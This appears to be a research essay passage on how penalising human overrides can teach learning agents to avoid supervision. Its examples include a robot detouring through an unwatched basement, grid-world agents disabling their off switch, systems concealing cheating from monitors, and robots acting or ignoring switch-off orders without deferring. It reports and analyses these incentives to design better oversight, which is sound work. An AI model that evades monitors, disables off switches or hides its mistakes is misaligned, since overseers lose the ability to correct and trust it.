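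This can happen even if the agent has no concept of a supervisor, because it is enough that some states lead to more penalties than others. The same was true of the driving agents that learned to rely on being rescued, which is the opposite failure. A copilot that overrides a human doesn't have this incentive, because it can avoid the penalty by passing on the human's command.

### A detour around the supervisor

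Suppose a delivery robot can take a supervised corridor or go round through a basement where nobody watches. In the corridor, its mistakes lead to 0.3 overrides per trip on average. The detour takes longer, which costs 1 point. The robot makes as many mistakes there, but nobody corrects them. Leaving out the reward for the delivery itself, the routes are worth

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{corridor:}\quad & -0.3\lambda,\\
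\text{detour:}\quad & -1,
\end{aligned}
$$

so any penalty above $1/0.3 \approx 3.33$ makes the detour the better choice. The intervention count then drops to zero, although the robot's work is no better.

The example assumes that the task reward leaves out the harm from uncorrected mistakes. If the reward subtracted $h$ points for each one, the threshold would rise to $3.33 + h$. But designers often add a human supervisor because the reward doesn't include some kinds of harm, such as a scratched door or a frightened visitor.

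Now suppose the robot can also drive carefully in the corridor, which loses 0.5 points in time and cuts the overrides to 0.1 per trip. Careful driving is worth $-0.5 - 0.1\lambda$. It is the best choice at penalties between 2.5 and 5, so in that range the penalty has the effect the designer wanted. Above 5 the robot takes the detour. A designer who gets good results at 4 and raises the penalty to 6 to remove the last few overrides will remove them, but only because the robot stops using the corridor.

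A budget has the same weakness. Careful driving alone doesn't meet a limit of 0.05 overrides per trip, so the multiplier rises to 5. The robot can then meet the limit by driving carefully on half its trips and taking the detour on the rest.

In RLIF, Luo and colleagues give the agent a reward of −1 for each override and no other reward, so the detour's length isn't penalized. The corridor is worth −0.3 and the basement 0, however long the detour through it takes.

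The driving experiments give little evidence of how often this happens in practice. The expert program in Peng and colleagues' experiments checked every step on every road, so their agents had no unsupervised route to find. In the closest result, agents avoided takeovers by staying parked. In a different setting, Saunders and colleagues saw a learner defeat an automated blocker.

### Learners that ignore overrides

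Overrides can teach an agent to avoid a task even without a penalty. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, it earns only 0.5 on average for carrying boxes, so it learns to stay indoors.

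"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) calls a learner safely interruptible if it eventually acts as though nobody would ever interrupt it again, and proves that Q-learning has this property. Q-learning's update target uses the value of the best next action, even when a human is about to replace that action. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of the next action actually carried out, so an interruption that leads to little reward lowers the value of the states before it. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if the next action used in its target is drawn from the agent's own policy.

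The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A human who always interrupts in some situation would prevent this, so the probability of an interruption has to stay below 1, though it can approach 1 over time.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this result to a much wider range of overrides. It adds a function to the Markov decision process, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ reaches the environment in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without overrides, this probability is $\pi(a \mid s)$. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in one situation before trusting it in another.

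Langlois and Everitt then compare three learning objectives: maximising total reward, satisfying the equation behind Q-learning, and acting on the estimated value of the current policy. All three lead to the best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process. With overrides, they can lead to different policies, and the third objective has two versions.

| Objective | Example | Response to overrides |
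|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Evolution strategies, which vary the whole policy and keep what scores well | Takes all of them into account |
| Value of the best next action | Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Policy value, next action from the agent's own policy | "Virtual" Sarsa | Ignores them |
| Policy value, next action as executed | "Empirical" Sarsa | Takes later ones into account, but not one at the current step |

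An agent that takes overrides into account can steer toward states where overrides are rarer, as the robot does when it chooses the basement, or it can change its proposals so that they don't trigger overrides. Maximising total reward gives an agent an incentive to do both. Empirical Sarsa gives it an incentive only to choose different states, and the other two objectives give it neither incentive.

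In small grid-world experiments, whether an agent learned to avoid having its actions changed depended on its learning algorithm. In one experiment, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it. In another, the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions would be random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they don't account for changes to their actions.

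Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can sometimes choose between these responses. If the training data contain the action the agent proposed, before the whisky changed it, the change becomes part of the environment and a Q-learning agent learns to avoid the bottle.

An agent that ignores overrides can also lose a lot of reward. In a third environment, the reward function had a flaw, and a supervisor blocked any agent that exploited it in a test. The Q-learning agents kept trying to exploit the flaw even though the supervisor kept stopping them. Langlois and Everitt call this arguably the best outcome, since it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

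### Why a penalty removes this protection

Both papers assume that the reward depends only on the state and the executed action. A penalty for overrides breaks that assumption. The robot earns $r$ if it brakes for a visitor, but $r - \lambda$ if the human overrides it and brakes in the same state, even though the executed action is the same. Neither paper considers such a penalty, so what follows is derived from their definitions.

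The designer has to decide which action the penalty belongs to. Suppose it is the executed action, which is what Q-learning normally records. The average reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$r(s,a) - \lambda f(s,a),$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the share of times that $a$ reached the environment because of an override. Say the corridor has one difficult spot, where the human replaces a wrong action on 30 per cent of trips. The executed action there is always the right one, and its value falls by $0.3\lambda$. Q-learning still uses the value of the best next action, but that value now includes the penalty. Unless the critic overrates the wrong action, for which it has no data, the robot prefers the detour at any penalty above 3.33, just as before.

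If the penalty belongs to the proposed action instead, the override becomes part of the environment, like the whisky. With $q(s,a)$ as the probability that the human overrides action $a$ in state $s$, and $\tilde r(s,a)$ as the average task reward after any override, the robot faces an ordinary Markov decision process with reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) - \lambda q(s,a).$$

Q-learning finds the best policy for this process, and that policy favours states where $q$ is low, either because the robot acts well there or because nobody is watching.

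Peng and colleagues had to penalise the proposed action to stop their agents from relying on rescue. This leaves room for the other failure, because the penalty can also influence the agent's choice of route. One possible compromise is to penalise an action only for the override it immediately triggers, without using a critic to propagate the penalty to earlier states. The choice of route would then depend on task reward alone, but the agent would learn less from late interventions.

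### Charging for the mistake

If a reviewer could tell good overrides from bad ones, a designer could have them review each override and penalise the agent only for the warranted ones. This would make the penalty fairer, since people's corrections are often wrong, as the *Q-OIL* experiment showed. If 60 per cent of the overrides in the corridor are warranted, the expected penalty falls to $0.18\lambda$ and the threshold for the detour rises from 3.33 to about 5.6. The incentive to take the detour is weaker but remains, because the review doesn't cover mistakes in the basement.

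Penalising mistakes wherever they happen would deal with that. Suppose the robot makes 0.3 mistakes per trip on either route, and reviewers later find a share $d_1$ of those in the corridor and $d_2$ of those in the basement. The detour now pays only if

$$0.3\,\lambda\,(d_1 - d_2) > 1 .$$

If reviewers find 90 per cent of mistakes in the corridor and 70 per cent in the basement, the robot prefers the basement only if the penalty exceeds 16.7. If they find the same share in both places, no penalty will make it prefer the basement. This assumes that reviewers can recognise a mistake from a recording, without having been there to correct it.

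*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) derives a condition of the same form for AI systems that cheat on tasks and lose the reward when a monitor detects it. With the task reward set to 1, concealed cheating beats open cheating when the reduction in the chance of detection exceeds the payoff given up to conceal it. Adding a fine makes concealment more attractive, much as a higher penalty makes the basement more attractive than the corridor.

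Hochberg also considers rewarding the system for honestly reporting that it can't do a task. The delivery robot's equivalent would be a way to ask for help with a small point deduction. If the deduction is less than 1 point and asking prevents the override, asking on every trip scores higher than the detour, whatever the size of the penalty, though it takes up more of the human's time. In Hochberg's simulations with a single neural network, honest reports often failed to replace concealed cheating unless the reward for them began before the penalty. The model has not been tested in real training.

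SAILR, by Wagener and colleagues, is the best-supported way to penalize the mistake. Its automatic rule applies everywhere, so the learner can't escape it by going where fewer people are watching. Its guarantee requires every state to have an action that the rule allows. If the backup is something the learner can't do itself, such as a kill switch, the designer has to check this condition separately. A human who sometimes overrides good actions provides no such guarantee.

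### Fixing the supervision in advance

Another option is to choose in advance when to supervise, regardless of what the agent does. If a lottery selects 40 per cent of trips for supervision, whichever route the agent takes, both routes average 0.12 overrides per trip, so the detour is 1 point worse at any penalty size.

The supervisor must be able to follow the robot into the basement, and the robot must not be able to tell which trips are supervised, or it may drive carefully only on those. The lottery also leaves 60 per cent of trips without a human to prevent an accident, so it suits tasks where mistakes are tolerable or an automatic safeguard can stop them. Orseau and Armstrong leave open a related case, in which the agent knows in advance when it will be interrupted and ought to prepare for it.

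Peng and colleagues' expert program supervised the agents constantly, which amounts to a fixed schedule. The agents drove well alone afterwards, but the study had no comparison group of agents that could avoid supervision, so it only weakly supports fixing the schedule.

Another approach is to avoid trading overrides against task reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate objectives for deferring to humans, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task, ranked in strict order of priority. If accepting supervision ranked above delivery time, no saving in time could justify avoiding the supervisor. The paper proves an upper bound on the probability that the agent violates these priorities, even when it has learned them imperfectly. The designer still has to define what counts as accepting supervision,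 and a low override count would be a bad definition.

### Treating an override as information

An override can also tell an agent something about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but isn't sure what it is. The robot has an action in mind that is worth $U$ to the human. It can take the action at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

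$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi_h(U)\,U\bigr] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\},$$

where $\pi_h(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$.

Suppose a robot thinks an action is worth 4 with probability 0.75 and −8 with probability 0.25. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. A human who knows the true value blocks the action only when it is bad, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 3 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or not acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The robot has no reason to avoid being overridden, because the human blocks only actions that would make things worse.

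The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 2.5. At 40 per cent it is worth 1, the same as acting at once. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect human, and prefers not to wait for one who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also describes how a robot has less incentive to defer when it is certain of the human's wishes and knows the human can be irrational. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants isn't a good solution, because it makes the robot less useful.

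Adding a large enough penalty for overrides to the example reverses the result. With a perfect human, waiting leads to an override a quarter of the time, so with a penalty of $\lambda$ per override, waiting is worth $3 - 0.25\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 8, the robot does better by acting without asking. A designer who wants an agent to treat overrides as information therefore can't also penalize them heavily.

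*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* similarly concludes that if asking for feedback has any drawback, such as taking up the human's time, the best robot will sometimes act on an uncertain plan without asking. The essay also shows that in a game with many rounds, the robot may ignore an order to switch off because it could still do something useful later. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "switch off" restores the original result.

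Deference can also fail when each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant has a program that deletes files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the program was made for. An old program does little damage on the new system, but a new program crashes the old one. If the assistant always asks the human before running the program, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old programs at once and asks only about new ones, the average is 1.75. The assistant does best by sometimes not asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. Giving the human more information can even make an optimal assistant ask less often.

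These results all concern ideal agents in small games. Proxy Value Propagation trained driving agents from overrides without a penalty, but the agents had no way to avoid supervision in its tests.

People also override machines for reasons other than disagreement. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a plant operator who ignores an AI system's advice to replace a pump. The operator has a spare ready and wants to see whether the pump fails as predicted. An agent that treated this override as evidence of a bad recommendation would be mistaken.

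### What a falling count can mean

The number of overrides also depends on the supervisor. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes an hour and the supervisor corrects 90 per cent of them. Three quite different changes would cut the number of overrides by half:

| Change | Mistakes per hour | Overrides per hour | Uncorrected mistakes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| The agent makes half as many mistakes | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
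| The supervisor catches half as many | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| The agent does half its work unsupervised | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Asking a supervisor to intervene less can produce the third of these results. If they know that each takeover counts against a budget, they may hold back when they are unsure, and some of those cases will be real mistakes. Herrmann warns against both trusting AI too much, which lets errors through, and trusting it too little, which wastes effort on checks. Herrmann also argues that people shouldn't have to monitor AI constantly, but that they can't control what they don't review. The chapter doesn't measure missed errors. Li and colleagues' driving experiment provides a partial measure, because each of the 30 or so safety violations during training was a mistake that the human didn't prevent.

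An inattentive supervisor can also make the agent worse. At a penalty of 4, the delivery robot drives carefully if the supervisor catches every mistake. If the supervisor catches only half, careful driving prevents 0.1 overrides per trip instead of 0.2. That is worth 0.4 points, less than the 0.5 points the robot loses by taking longer, so it stops driving carefully. Its mistakes triple, from 0.1 to 0.3 per trip, while overrides rise only from 0.1 to 0.15.

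A second person who reviews a random sample of all the agent's work, including the unsupervised part, could distinguish improvement from the other two changes in the table. If this reviewer finds 80 per cent of mistakes, the number found falls from 8 to 4 an hour when the agent improves and stays at 8 otherwise. Hochberg proposes a similar comparison between the monitor used in training and an independent one. The reviewer's findings must not affect the reward, or the agent may learn to avoid mistakes only where the reviewer would notice them. If the reviewer misses the same mistakes as the supervisor, both counts can fall even if the agent has not improved.
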